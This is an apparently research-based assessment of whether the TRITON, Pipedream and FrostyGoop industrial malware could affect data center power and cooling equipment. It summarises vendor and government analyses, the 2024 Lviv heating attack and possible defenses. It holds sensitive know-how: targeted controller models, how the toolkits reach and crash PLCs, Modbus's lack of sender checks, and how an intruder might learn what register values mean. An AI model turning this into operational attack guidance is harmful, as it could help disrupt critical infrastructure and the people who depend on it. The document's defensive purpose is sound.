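TRITON targets Triconex safety controllers, and a data hall probably has none. Its main protections are interlocks, protection relays, and fire panels, which monitor smoke detectors and set off alarms or fire suppression. Jeffries and colleagues note that safety logic built from relays is at less risk of cyberattack. A mechanical linkage in a transfer switch is safer still because it has no program to change. Many modern protection relays, however, are small computers with network connections. An attacker might be able to tamper with those, but would need a tool other than TRITON.

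An on-site power plant is a more plausible place to find a Triconex controller. A gas turbine needs a system that shuts off its fuel if it spins too fast or loses its flame, and the gas supply needs valves that close when the pressure becomes unsafe. These functions resemble the burner management that Triconex controllers performed at the refinery. The plant's designers can assign them to the turbine maker's control system, a separate safety controller, or hardwired relays, and many plants use a combination.

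The public evidence doesn't show which of these arrangements AI campuses use, because no public description of a campus appears to name its safety controllers. Schneider Electric (2018) lists power among the industries for which it designed the Tricon CX, the successor to the controller that TRITON attacked. A power plant could therefore reasonably buy one, but this is a sales description and doesn't mention data centers. Emerson's account of the off-grid campus is about coordinating generators and energy storage, which is a job for the normal controls.

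The age of the equipment also matters. A new power plant is unlikely to receive a controller with software from before 2018, but a data center campus that takes over an existing power station could inherit one. The operator would have to check the processor model and software version to find out.

The refinery's unplanned shutdown was a good outcome compared with an explosion, but at a campus that makes all its own electricity, an unplanned shutdown of the generators would achieve much of what an attacker wants. An attacker there could settle for a safety trip, the easier of the two outcomes Dragos describes. TRITON would offer little advantage, though, because Dragos points out that an intruder who can already load programs into the controller can trip the plant without installing a hidden function. Spare generators or batteries might also carry the load after a trip.

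### How far the tool transfers

TRITON can't even communicate with the ordinary equipment in a data hall, because it uses the protocol of the Triconex engineering software, while cooling and power equipment mostly uses Modbus or BACnet. The same is true of Schneider's Modicon PLCs, SpaceLogic building controllers and Galaxy UPS units, even though Schneider also makes Triconex.

CISA found a file in the toolkit with error-checking functions for several standards, including Modbus, that the Triconex protocol doesn't use. CISA says the file could, at worst, be a sign that the developers were working on a second tool for other control systems, but CISA has no hard evidence of this. The functions only check whether a message has arrived intact, so they don't let TRITON command a Modbus device.

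TRITON could work against a campus power plant that has a Triconex controller with the affected processor and software. The attacker would also need access to the safety network, and the controller's key would have to be left in the program position. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM (V1.1)* (2021) warns of vulnerabilities in newer models that could let an attacker disrupt service and reset a module. TRITON doesn't exploit those flaws, but they are a reason to install updates.

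Nobody has demonstrated that TRITON can be transferred from one site to another. The attackers probably had about a year inside the refinery's networks and made two attempts on its controllers, and both times they shut down the plant by mistake. If they wanted to disable the plant's protections unnoticed, they failed even at the site they had prepared TRITON for. At a campus power plant, they would have to start again with different machinery and safety logic.

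### The key and other protections

The physical key switch is the most important defense, at least before an infection. Dragos advises operators to keep it in the "run" or "remote" position except during programming, because both settings block the initial installation. Neither setting removes TRITON from a controller that already has it, and CISA found that the hidden function accepts commands whatever the key's position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to remove the key, store it securely, and set up an alarm for when a controller is in program mode. At the refinery, the key's protection depended on staff turning it back after each job, and on some controllers they had not.

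The next protection is a separate network. The FBI recommends isolating safety controllers and the workstations that program them, with a one-way gateway if other systems need their data. Dragos describes a less strict version, in which a firewall lets the rest of the plant read from the safety system but not write to it. With either arrangement, engineers have to go to the workstation in person to change the safety logic, which is inconvenient but should rarely be necessary.

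CISA has less confidence in the security features built into the controllers. Triconex controllers can restrict which network addresses connect to them, and later models require signed programs. Neither is reliable once an intruder controls the engineering workstation, because that computer has legitimate access. An infection is also hard to confirm. Dragos found that malware on the controller could hide from every interface available to a normal user. The malware exists only in memory, so cutting the power removes it but also destroys the evidence.

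Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protections that work even if the safety controller doesn't, such as pressure relief valves. They also want operators to consider a cyberattack when they look for the cause of a failure. The June trip gave the refinery two months' warning before the August shutdown, but the engineers who investigated it were looking for a broken part. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 observable signs of the intrusion that preceded the shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively likely to be noticed.

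## Could Pipedream control data center PLCs?

Pipedream, also called Incontroller, covers much more equipment than TRITON. It works with several ordinary PLCs that a manufacturer could put inside a chiller or a coolant distribution unit (CDU). One of its components can also reach controllers from other makers through the servers that collect their data. However, public analyses describe no module for the PLCs whose use in data centers is best documented, such as Rockwell's ControlLogix, Siemens' S7-1500 and Schneider's M580.

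### A toolkit without a known victim

Dragos and Mandiant were analyzing Pipedream by early 2022, Mandiant in collaboration with Schneider Electric. On April 13, CISA issued the main public warning, *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022), jointly with the US Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the FBI. In its white paper *PIPEDREAM*, published the same month, Dragos expressed "high confidence" that nobody had yet used the toolkit to disrupt or destroy anything.

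Pipedream has no known victim, so public knowledge of it comes from people who read its code or ran it in a laboratory. With TRITON, investigators could examine a refinery that had shut down twice. Pipedream's intended target is also unknown, though Dragos thought liquefied natural gas and electric power facilities were likely. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska (2022), two Mandiant analysts, judge in their presentation *INCONTROLLER* that a state very likely sponsored the toolkit, because it took great expertise to build and would be of limited use to criminals who want money. They call the evidence of a Russian connection limited and circumstantial. Dragos, which doesn't attribute malware to countries, calls the developers Chernovite.

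The toolkit may also have been unfinished. Schneider Electric's *Security Bulletin* (2022) describes it as "still in development", and later tests found broken code in it.

### Five components

Dragos and Mandiant use different names for the components.

| Dragos' name | Mandiant's name | Works on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evilscholar | CODECALL | Schneider Electric PLCs, and potentially other CODESYS and Modbus devices | Finding, accessing, manipulating and disabling controllers |
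| Badomen | OMSHELL | Omron PLCs and servo drives | The same for Omron equipment |
| Mousehole | TAGRUN | OPC UA servers | Reading and changing process values |
| Dusttunnel | ICECORE | Windows computers | Exploring a computer and controlling it remotely |
| Lazycargo | No separate name | Windows computers | Exploiting a flawed motherboard driver to gain deeper access |

An attacker can use any of these components alone. In Assante and Lee's two-stage model, the two Windows components mainly serve the break-in, and the three industrial components serve the attack on the equipment. The industrial components are useful only to someone who already has access to the OT network.

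According to CISA, the attacker could then use the Schneider tool to search the network for PLCs and guess their passwords. The tool can cut a user's connection to a PLC, probably to capture the password when the user logs in again. It can also block a PLC's communications, or crash the PLC so that staff have to restart it and restore its configuration. The Omron tool can copy files to and from a PLC and install a program on it that takes further commands. More generally, the toolkit lets attackers load malicious code into a device or change its settings. The Schneider tool can also send Modbus commands, as FrostyGoop can.

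According to *INCONTROLLER* (2022), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog of attack techniques, the toolkit can also relay messages through a Schneider PLC to other devices on the PLC's network. If a firewall lets an engineering workstation communicate with one PLC, an intruder on that workstation might be able to reach other equipment the firewall was supposed to protect.

### Which models are on the list?

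CISA names six Schneider controllers: the TM251, TM241, M258, M238, LMC058 and LMC078. Schneider usually calls the first two the M251 and M241. CISA also names Omron's NJ and NX series and related parts such as a servo drive, which precisely controls a motor's speed and position. It warns that both lists may be incomplete. CISA's May 25, 2022, revision lists the same models.

The list does not include the Modicon M340 or M580, the two Modicon lines with a published link to data centers or critical buildings. Their absence removes the best-documented overlap between Pipedream and Schneider's data center equipment. It is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Schneider tool imitates a workstation running the engineering software for Schneider's machine controllers, and engineers program the M340 and M580 with a different package. An attacker would need to develop a new module for them.

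Two of the six listed models, the LMC058 and LMC078, are motion controllers, which position the moving parts of machines and have little obvious use in a cooling plant. The M241, M251 and M258 are more relevant because a chiller or CDU could contain one.

Analysts also disagree about how well the toolkit supports each model. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska found a module for the M251, while the M258 appears in the code as a user name and the smaller M221 only as a reference. Dragos lists the M221 as a target, but CISA does not. So a model being on one of these lists doesn't prove that the toolkit can control it.

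### Why other brands may be affected

The Schneider tool communicates with its main targets through CODESYS, software that Schneider Electric, ABB, WAGO, Phoenix Contact and many other manufacturers use. According to Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026), which cites the CODESYS company's own figures, more than 500 manufacturers use it in about 1,000 types of device, and well over 10 million compatible controllers are in service.

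Pipedream depends mostly on native functions, the ones legitimate engineers use. CODESYS controllers accept new programs over the network because engineers need to load them, and Pipedream sends the same kinds of request. A software update can require a password for that function, but can't remove it without making the controller useless. By contrast, a tool that exploited a flaw in one Schneider model would probably stop working when Schneider fixed the flaw, and would probably never have worked on a WAGO controller.

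Dragos' *CHERNOVITE's PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* argues that a focus on the equipment's maker is "misplaced" and that the toolkit's functions could work across hundreds of different controllers. It also says that Pipedream exploits no vulnerabilities in Schneider or Omron products. That was wrong for Omron, because Dragos later found that the Omron tool uses a login hard-coded into the controller's software, which counts as a vulnerability. It was also too strong for Schneider, because Dragos reported vulnerabilities to Schneider Electric and the CODESYS company in June 2022 after using the Schneider tool to alter a controller's logic. The Schneider tool still relies on native functions to copy a program from a controller and load it back.

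### What happened when Dragos ran it

Dragos bought some of the targeted equipment and ran the toolkit against it. Dragos' *Analyzing PIPEDREAM* summarizes the results, which Wylie presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2022.

At first, the Schneider tool connected to an M241 and an M251 only if they were on a network of the right size, because its developer had made several wrong assumptions about how CODESYS communicates. After Dragos spent about two weeks repairing the code, the tool also connected to a Hitachi EHV+ controller and to a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer running CODESYS. Those connections are the best evidence that Pipedream can reach devices not made by Schneider.

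The Dragos team then tampered with the control logic on the M251. They could crash the logic or change how it set the controller's outputs. In both cases, the engineering workstation lost communication with the controller until someone power-cycled it. The summary reports this result only for the M251, and being able to connect to the Hitachi controller doesn't show that the team could control it.

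Dragos crashed an Omron NX1P2 controller and had some difficulty recovering it. Restoring it from a memory card failed, but for unknown reasons the attempt made a factory reset possible. In another test, changed logic raised a motor's speed from 40 degrees per second to its maximum of 18,000. Dragos had warned in its April white paper that owners might have to return disabled controllers to the manufacturer. The controllers in the published tests recovered without being returned, but recovery would take much longer for an operator with hundreds of units and no good backups than for a laboratory with one.

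The toolkit could not manipulate Omron's safety controllers. Both CISA and Dragos had listed one, the NX-SL3300, among the targets, and the white paper described a scenario in which attackers disabled emergency shutdown systems. But when Dragos configured the real device, it found that safety logic goes through a separate interface, with its own validation steps, that Pipedream doesn't support. Dragos said adding that support was "undoubtedly" the next step in the toolkit's development. No public report since then has shown that anyone added it.

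### Does "hundreds of controllers" hold up?

Dragos connected the repaired tool to four of the roughly 1,000 kinds of CODESYS device. Two of the four are not made by Schneider, and because they have little in common except CODESYS, it is plausible that many more kinds would respond. But each maker adapts CODESYS to its own hardware, and Kapellmann Zafra and Proska note that some of the tool's features, such as device identification and its password list, may be specific to one maker. They found no sign that the developers were interested in any other specific devices.

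The larger obstacle for an attacker is logging in to the controller. According to CERT@VDE, which publishes security advisories for industrial products, CODESYS controllers running versions before 3.5.14.0 had user management and encrypted communication turned off by default, so anyone who could reach one might be able to program it. Version 3.5.17.0 enforces user management by default. A separate CERT@VDE advisory covers weaknesses that a Dragos researcher reported, including poor checks for altered control logic. An attacker can exploit those weaknesses only after logging in. Owners can also choose to require digitally signed control logic, which makes the controller refuse to run a modified program.

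Pipedream's main way into a recent controller with a strong, unique password is to guess the password, which should fail. Requiring a login should protect the control logic, though it may not stop the functions that only block the controller's communications. The claim about hundreds of controllers is therefore much stronger for old or carelessly configured devices than for new ones.

Nobody knows how many devices are in each group. CODESYS fixes its own software, but its *Security information* says that each device maker decides whether and when to adopt an update, so a controller delivered in 2024 could contain much older software. Makers may also leave their own security gaps. Forescout, a security company, found that Festo controllers accepted some commands without authentication by default, and that the CODESYS advisories on the underlying problem had not indicated which makers' devices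 it affected. A 2023 Schneider Electric advisory warned that sensitive system files were exposed on controllers whose owners had not configured user management.

A flaw announced on December 2, 2026, weakens the argument from logins because it lets an attacker run code on a CODESYS controller without logging in. Limes Security found the flaw and demonstrated it on a Schneider M241, which is also on the Pipedream list. On its laboratory devices, the company could make its changes survive a restart. The attacker needs network access to the interface that engineers use to program the controller. As of December 3, the CODESYS company had fixed 13 of the 26 affected products and planned to fix the others that month, according to The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026). Owners of hardware PLCs usually can't install these fixes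 directly and have to wait for the device maker.

Nothing connects this flaw to Pipedream. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, and Limes is withholding the details while makers prepare updates. But Pipedream's developers designed it to accept new modules, and a module that bypassed the login would remove newer CODESYS controllers' best defense against the toolkit. Until the updates arrive, owners have to rely on keeping intruders off the network.

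### Inside a chiller or a CDU

Any Pipedream target in a data center's cooling plant is most likely inside packaged equipment. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska say that manufacturers often embed the targeted controllers in machinery, sometimes without the user's knowledge. In a data center, that machinery could include chillers, CDUs, pump sets, water treatment units and generator packages. Limes lists ABB, which sells PLCs to data centers, among the manufacturers that use CODESYS, but doesn't say in which products.

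No public source appears to document a CODESYS controller in a particular data center's cooling or power unit. It would be surprising if none existed, given how many manufacturers use the software, but the number could be small. Several of the documented systems use PLCs from Rockwell, Siemens or Emerson, none of which is on CISA's list. Omron equipment is even less likely to be present. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska describe the targeted PLCs as suited to advanced motion control, and cooling pumps don't need servo motors. A campus with its own electrical switchyard might be an exception, because servo motors can operate vacuum breakers there, according to Dragos.

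If a CDU contains an M251 with an easily guessed password, and an intruder has reached the CDU's network, Pipedream could provide both protocol and device transfer. The intruder could read the control logic, replace it, or crash the controller. Crashing the controller would be easiest because it requires no understanding of the logic.

The physical effect of a crash is harder to predict. The pumps might stop, continue at their last speed, or switch to a preset one. Some pump drives, such as those in Excool's CDUs, have their own fallback controls. The effect would depend more on the manufacturer's choice of fallback than on anything in Pipedream. A more deliberate attack, such as reducing the coolant flow while the operators' screens still look normal, would require understanding the PLC's program. Pipedream can copy that program, but the intruder would have to work out which part controls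 the pumps and which part reports to the BMS.

Packaged equipment may need less of this work than a cooling plant designed for one building. A manufacturer probably loads nearly the same program into every CDU of a given model, so what an attacker learned about one unit could apply to others. The attacker would still have to learn how the units work together at each site, because each site decides how many to install, how to connect them and what happens when one fails.

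An operator can reduce the risk without knowing what is inside each unit. Dragos suggests connecting critical packaged systems to the main controls with hardwired signals where feasible, instead of a network link. A wire that carries only a start signal or a temperature reading can't carry a new program. But the BMS then receives much less information, and AI data halls are moving toward closer digital connections between cooling and computing. If a network link is necessary, CISA advises letting the controllers communicate only with approved workstations, changing default passwords, and keeping offline backups that staff have checked for tampering. Dragos also recommends monitoring traffic between controllers as well as traffic entering and leaving the network, because Pipedream can use one PLC to reach another.

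### OPC UA servers

Pipedream's OPC UA tool depends less on the brand of PLC. An OPC UA server collects values from controllers and provides them to other software in a common format. A data center with equipment from several makers might use one to pass readings to its BMS or power monitoring system, although there appears to be no public figure for how many do.

Dragos tested Pipedream on a server connected to Rockwell PLCs, which ran a small model of a water pipeline. Pipedream has no Rockwell module, but Dragos could use it to control the PLCs through the server. Dragos raised the maximum pressure setting from 15 to 100 pounds per square inch, ran the pump at full speed and closed a valve. The pressure soon rose above the safe level. Some data centers use Rockwell PLCs for power monitoring and building management, so this result is more relevant to them than the tests on Omron motors.

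An OPC UA server can also help an attacker learn about a site. Unlike a Modbus device, it usually organizes its values under names, and engineers tend to choose names that other engineers will understand. In Kapellmann Zafra and Proska's attack scenario, the attacker uses Pipedream's OPC UA tool to identify targets and learn about the physical process. This tool is the only part of Pipedream that clearly reduces both site-specific engineering and the work of communicating with equipment.

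The Dragos test favored the attacker in some ways. Dragos had built the pipeline and knew what each value did, and the summary mentions no independent protection that would have stopped the pump. At a real site, the tool can affect equipment by changing a value only if the server allows the tool's account to write that value and the controller acts on it. A server that only passes readings to a screen would let an intruder deceive the operators but not run the pumps.

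OPC UA has better security features than standard Modbus, but the owner has to turn them on. Pipedream gets in with default, stolen or guessed passwords, and CISA says that proper configuration can significantly reduce the threat. Proper configuration means authenticating the software that connects as well as the user, and keeping an explicit list of trusted connections. A properly configured server can still be vulnerable if its software has flaws. For example, CODESYS's advisory list includes a 2025 entry for an authentication bypass in its OPC UA server.

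### Could less skilled attackers use it?

CISA says the modules enable "lower-skilled cyber actors to emulate higher-skilled actor capabilities." The tools have a command console that resembles the target device's interface, and they automate much of the work. Dragos also found the tools easy to use and inferred that the developers expected operators to know less than the developers themselves did.

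The claim is convincing for the functions Pipedream automates. A person who has never studied CODESYS could use it to search for PLCs, try passwords and perhaps crash a controller. But neither CISA nor Dragos describes a test with inexperienced users, and Dragos' specialists had to repair the Schneider tool before it worked reliably. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska describe the code as large and complex, and say an attacker would almost certainly modify it. A less skilled group would therefore need help from Pipedream's developers, or a better version.

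A simpler interface also doesn't give an attacker knowledge of the plant. An attacker with no engineering background could switch off a controller and see what happened, which might be enough if they only wanted disruption. To overheat a particular data hall, they would still have to understand its pumps, backup units and alarms.

### Has anyone used it since?

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly reported the use of Pipedream against a victim or the release of a new version. The MITRE ATT&CK entry, last modified on May 12, 2026, lists the toolkit's techniques but no campaign. Schneider controllers were among attackers' targets in 2026 (IOActive, 2026), but no public report connects those attacks to Pipedream.

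The developers may have abandoned the toolkit after its exposure, since defenders now know how to recognize it, or they may have continued in private, as Dragos expected in 2022. The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that Pipedream hasn't caused a major outage, because several security companies know its code and would probably look for it after one. It is weaker evidence that no controller contains Pipedream. Dragos warned that malicious code could remain on a PLC for years, because finding it requires a forensic examination of the PLC's internal software.

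## Could FrostyGoop affect the Modbus equipment in a data center?

FrostyGoop can exchange messages with almost any device that accepts Modbus over Ethernet, and 83% of the OT devices that Claroty counted in data centers use Modbus. It is far simpler than TRITON or Pipedream because it has no built-in information about particular controllers, so an attacker has to supply it. The danger to a data center therefore depends on which devices accept changes over Modbus and how easily an outsider can find out what their register values mean.

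### How Modbus works

Modicon, now a Schneider Electric brand, created Modbus in 1979 for its PLCs. In each exchange, a client, such as a BMS, sends a request to a device, such as a chiller's controller. The request specifies whether to read or write a value, the number that identifies that value, and, for a write, the new value. The device replies with the data or a confirmation, but never starts an exchange itself.

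The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b3* (2012) sorts these values into four tables. Two contain single bits, which suit on/off states, and two contain numbers from 0 to 65,535. One table of each kind is read-only. FrostyGoop uses only holding registers, which are the numbers that a client can both read and write.

Before acting on a request, a device checks that it supports the operation, that the register exists, and that the value is acceptable, and it returns an error code if any check fails. None of these checks verifies the sender, so the device treats a valid request from an intruder exactly like one from the BMS. Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes a secure version of the protocol that uses digital certificates to authenticate both sides and protects messages from tampering. But it is a separate protocol, and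 a product that lists only "Modbus" among its features may not support it.

The specification also doesn't define what any register is for. It calls the link between register numbers and a device's functions "totally vendor device specific." Even a familiar quantity can be hard to recognize, because manufacturers scale values to avoid decimals. A device might report 1,198.2 volts as 11,982.

In a hypothetical example, an intruder writes the value 300 to the same register number on a CDU, a UPS and a power meter. The CDU uses that register for its target temperature in tenths of a degree, so the target becomes 30 °C. The UPS has no register with that number and discards the value. The power meter doesn't support writing and returns an error.

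The intruder may not be able to tell the first two results apart, because a device normally confirms a write by repeating part of the request. The Schneider Electric document *Modbus Installation and Troubleshooting for AP9635/41/43/44 Network Management Card* (Ware, 2022) describes this silent failure, in which the device neither stores nor rejects a write to an unused register. Even the successful write to the CDU might not last, because the BMS will soon replace the intruder's target if it regularly sends its own.

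### The heating failure in Lviv

The only known attack that links FrostyGoop to physical effects took place in January 2024 against Lvivteploenergo, a utility that supplies apartment buildings in Lviv, in western Ukraine, with heat and hot water. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report for Dragos, describes the attack using information from the Security Service of Ukraine.

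The intruders may have broken in on April 17, 2023, through a flaw in a router connected to the internet. By April 26 they had installed a web shell, a program that let them control a server remotely and tunnel into the network behind it. They copied stored login credentials in November and December. On January 22, 2024, they connected from internet addresses in Moscow, and the attack began late that evening.

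The router, four management servers and the heating controllers were not adequately separated from one another, so the intruders could send Modbus commands straight to the controllers, which were ENCO models from the Lithuanian company Axis. The intruders replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the utility relied on. According to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating*, they also made the controllers report cold water as hot, so the system pumped it to the buildings without heating it. The intruders did not try to destroy the controllers.

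The system's own logic did the damage by responding correctly to a false temperature. In a data center, the false reading would instead have to be too low. If the cooling logic in the Sacramento simulation received a constant reading of cool air, it would generate no cooling requests, however hot the server room became. But an intruder could do this over Modbus only if the device let a client overwrite a measurement. The attack probably wouldn't work on many devices, because they keep measurements in a read-only table or refresh them from the sensor too quickly for a false value to matter.

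Accounts of the harm in Lviv differ. Graham and colleagues report that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating and that the repair took almost two days. On January 23, LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reported the city council's smaller figure of 324 heating points shut down in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people. Of these, 175 were already working again, and the company planned to restore the rest by the end of the day. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* quotes the mayor as saying the failure happened "last night" and reports that heating had been restored, but only 30% of the hot water supply. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* reports that the security service later described "more than 600 households" and a quick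 recovery.

Six hundred buildings is plausible, since one heating point could serve more than one building, but 600 households is implausible because it would mean fewer than two per heating point. The local reports are better evidence for the duration because they date from the outage. Most residents were probably without heating for less than a day, and the two days may be the time the utility needed to repair everything.

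### How sure is Dragos that it was FrostyGoop?

Dragos found FrostyGoop in April 2024 while sorting through suspicious files, three months after the Lviv attack. It first judged, with low confidence, that the program was for testing, but changed this assessment after the security service shared details of the attack. Graham and colleagues then stated, without giving a confidence level, that the attackers had used FrostyGoop. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* is slightly more cautious, saying that they "likely used" it.

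Dragos has "moderate confidence" in a narrower claim, that someone had aimed FrostyGoop at ENCO controllers connected directly to the internet. It bases this claim on a configuration file that contained the address of an ENCO device. *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In*, an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced that address to Romania and found that the file contains only read commands. The file and several copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, on October 10, 2023, so FrostyGoop existed before the attack. This is consistent with Dragos' conclusion but doesn't prove it.

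Some industrial security specialists doubted that FrostyGoop was involved in the Lviv attack. Trout's *FrostyGoop Malware Report* summarizes objections from SCADASEC, an industrial security mailing list. One is that nothing in the public files points to Lviv. Another is that ENCO devices mainly collect readings from heat meters, with no evidence that they control heating. Axis' *ENCO Control Technical description* describes the device as a controller for district heating, hot water and ventilation that also collects meter data. This largely answers the second objection, but the first is still valid. Trout, which sells network security equipment, concludes that the evidence doesn't support FrostyGoop's involvement.

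Accounts also differ on where the program ran. Graham and colleagues wrote that the Modbus commands came from the attackers' own computers. SANS, a security training organization, points out that this kept the malware off the utility's network, where investigators could have found it. But a later Dragos infographic shows the attackers installing FrostyGoop on a workstation in the ENCO system. The attackers probably needed a different tool for the firmware change, because none of FrostyGoop's known functions can load firmware.

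FrostyGoop was probably the tool used in the Ukrainian attack. The public evidence is circumstantial, but Dragos had information from the Ukrainian investigation that it hasn't published in full. Which tool the attackers used matters less to a data center operator than it might seem, because if they sent ordinary Modbus commands, another Modbus program could have sent the same ones.

### What FrostyGoop needs from its user

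"It is a simple tool," Graham said, according to CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*. FrostyGoop is a Windows program with three operations: reading registers, writing one register, and writing several consecutive registers. The user has to provide the device's network address, the operation, the register number and, for a write, the new value. Without instructions, the program exits. A file can contain these instructions, and another can set a start time and delays between commands. FrostyGoop records the device's replies, including refusals.

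None of this is specific to ENCO. FrostyGoop's developers took its Modbus functions from a public code library. Dragos has moderate confidence that FrostyGoop could affect other Modbus devices. Unit 42 goes further and says the malware can attack any type of device that uses Modbus over Ethernet. FrostyGoop doesn't depend on a software flaw, so no patch would stop it.

FrostyGoop's simplicity also limits it. The published analyses describe no function for finding devices or identifying them. It cannot write the single-bit values that some manufacturers use for on/off commands, although others use registers for the same setting, which it can write. It doesn't use BACnet, so it can't reach BMS equipment that has no Modbus connection. A developer could probably add any of these functions, but the samples researchers have described don't include them.

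### UPS units and power meters

UPS units are among the equipment FrostyGoop is least able to affect, at least where they use the best-documented Schneider Electric cards. Ware's instructions cover plug-in network cards that connect UPS units to a data center's monitoring software or BMS. The cards let a client read registers but do not support the write command. A support page from APC, Schneider's UPS brand, lists several Galaxy models that use one of these cards. On a UPS connected only through such a card, FrostyGoop could read the battery's condition but couldn't turn the UPS off.

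Modbus may also be switched off. Network UPS Tools, an open-source project for monitoring UPS units, instructs owners of one APC model to enable Modbus on the front panel and notes that a network connection may require an extra card. Schneider Electric's *Network Management Card 2 and 3 Modbus Documentation Addendum* (2020) likewise instructs owners to enable Modbus on the card's serial port before using it. Network UPS Tools can only read from these APC units so far, but its developers expect to add write commands, so some UPS units probably accept writes through their built-in interface even though the network cards do not.

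Other manufacturers may make different choices. An Eaton manual, *Cybersecurity recommended secure hardening guidelines*, treats Modbus and BACnet as optional services that the owner can configure. Most of the UPS devices in Claroty's data use insecure protocols, but the share that an intruder could control through them is probably much lower.

A power meter can't open a breaker unless someone has wired it to one. Some meters have settings that a client can change, such as the ratio used to calculate the current in a cable from the smaller current in a sensor. A wrong ratio would make every later reading wrong. Operators might then overload a circuit or shut down healthy equipment, and the effect could be more direct if a controller uses the readings to decide when to disconnect loads. Changing the ratio would be a slower and less certain way to cause an outage than sending a command to a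 pump.

### Cooling equipment and generators

Cooling equipment is more exposed because remote changes are part of its normal operation. Motivair's CDU, for example, lets a BMS change set points over Modbus. Owners connect chillers to a BMS partly so that it can adjust the water temperature or start and stop machines as the load changes. Many chillers and CDUs with Modbus therefore probably accept writes, although no public survey shows how many.

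A write that the device accepts may still have little effect. A careful manufacturer limits the range of each setting, so that a chiller rejects a target of 60 °C however the request arrives. Equipment may also have a switch to make it ignore network commands while a technician is working on it. An intruder could still raise the coolant temperature by several degrees within the allowed range, which might matter in a densely packed AI data hall but go unnoticed in a lightly loaded one.

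Generator controllers often report fuel level, temperature and alarms over Modbus, and some accept commands to start or stop. An attacker would find it difficult to block a start over Modbus, because the transfer switch usually sends its start signal over a dedicated wire. A stop command during a power cut would be more serious if the controller accepted it. Many operators have little need for remote stopping and can ask the supplier to disable it. Hardwired interlocks can also prevent some dangerous combinations of commands.

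Whether FrostyGoop could affect a PLC programmed for one building depends on that program. The engineer who writes it decides which values to make available, whether a client can change them, and which register number each one has. Two PLCs of the same model in neighboring buildings could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same write.

### Gateways and serial links

Many older or cheaper devices have no Ethernet connection and use Modbus over a serial cable. According to Ware, one cable can connect up to 32 devices to a single controlling computer, which starts every exchange. FrostyGoop cannot send messages over a serial cable, so it cannot directly reach a chiller connected only this way. An intruder would first have to take over the computer at the other end.

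A gateway removes much of that protection because it accepts Modbus requests over Ethernet and passes them to the serial cable. One example is Schneider Electric's Panel Server, which collects data from electrical equipment. The company's *EcoStruxure Panel Server Cybersecurity Guide* (2026) says that the gateway service is on by default and that owners can turn it off separately for each of the device's network connections. A meter with no network port may be reachable from the building's network because someone installed a gateway to collect its readings.

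A request to a device behind a gateway must also include that device's number on the serial cable. The published descriptions of FrostyGoop's input don't mention a setting for this number, so it is unclear whether the known samples could choose between several devices on one cable. Even if they couldn't, this wouldn't be a reliable safeguard, because adding the setting would be a small change to the program.

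Gateways can also help defenders, because all requests to the serial devices pass through one point. If the gateway or a firewall in front of it allows only reads, it can block writes without interrupting monitoring. The Panel Server guide recommends turning off unused services and placing the device behind firewalls, but it does not describe a read-only setting.

### Learning what the numbers mean

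FrostyGoop can send valid requests, without modification, to almost any device that accepts Modbus over Ethernet and that the attacker can reach. However, the attacker has to learn what those requests do on each model, and sometimes on each software version.

Finding the register list for a standard product may not be very hard. Manufacturers publish these lists so that customers can connect the equipment to a BMS, and Schneider provides a separate list for each UPS model that has Modbus. An attacker who knows exactly which CDU a campus uses might find its register list in a manual. The same list would apply at any other site with that model.

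A PLC programmed for one building is harder to understand, because the list of registers may exist only in the engineer's project files. An intruder could try to infer what the registers mean by watching their values change. A number that rises every afternoon might be an outdoor temperature, but several numbers in a cooling plant would follow the same pattern. The Romanian configuration file, which contains only read commands, could be the work of someone still studying a device, but it could equally be a simple test. It isn't publicly known how the Lviv attackers learned which ENCO registers to change, but they apparently had nine months to work it out.

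Defenders have a chance to detect the attacker during this period of study. Dragos recommends monitoring Modbus traffic for unusual behavior, and its product raises an alarm when a device receives its first write or when a request comes from outside the OT network. Such alarms should work well in a data center, where the BMS tends to read the same registers at regular intervals and few computers have a reason to write. Antivirus software is less useful, since no product on VirusTotal recognized FrostyGoop as malicious when Dragos discovered it.

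Removing equipment from the public internet is the simplest measure, but it is unclear how many devices this would protect. Graham and colleagues counted more than 46,000 industrial devices worldwide that were reachable from the internet over Modbus. Unit 42 counted nearly 1.1 million in one month in 2024. The two groups must have been counting different things, and neither says how many of the devices belong to data centers.

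### ZionSiphon

A later program, ZionSiphon, also tries to write to devices over Modbus. It appears to target Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and the first sample dates from June 29, 2025, just after that month's war between Israel and Iran (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Darktrace, which named the program, reported in April 2026 that it has functions for sabotaging chlorine levels and water pressure. According to *ZionSiphon* (Sivesind, 2026), Darktrace's analysts thought it might be an unfinished version.

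ZionSiphon doesn't work. A mistake in its targeting logic prevents it from running as intended. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* disputes coverage suggesting that a small correction would make it dangerous, because the code behind the mistake is also broken. The program tries to recognize a desalination plant by looking for particular programs and folders on the infected computer, but Dragos found that all of them are fictional. Dragos thinks the developer got them from a large language model's guesses about what such a plant might contain. The configuration files that the program tries to alter are also fictional, and Dragos calls its Modbus communication "unrealistic."

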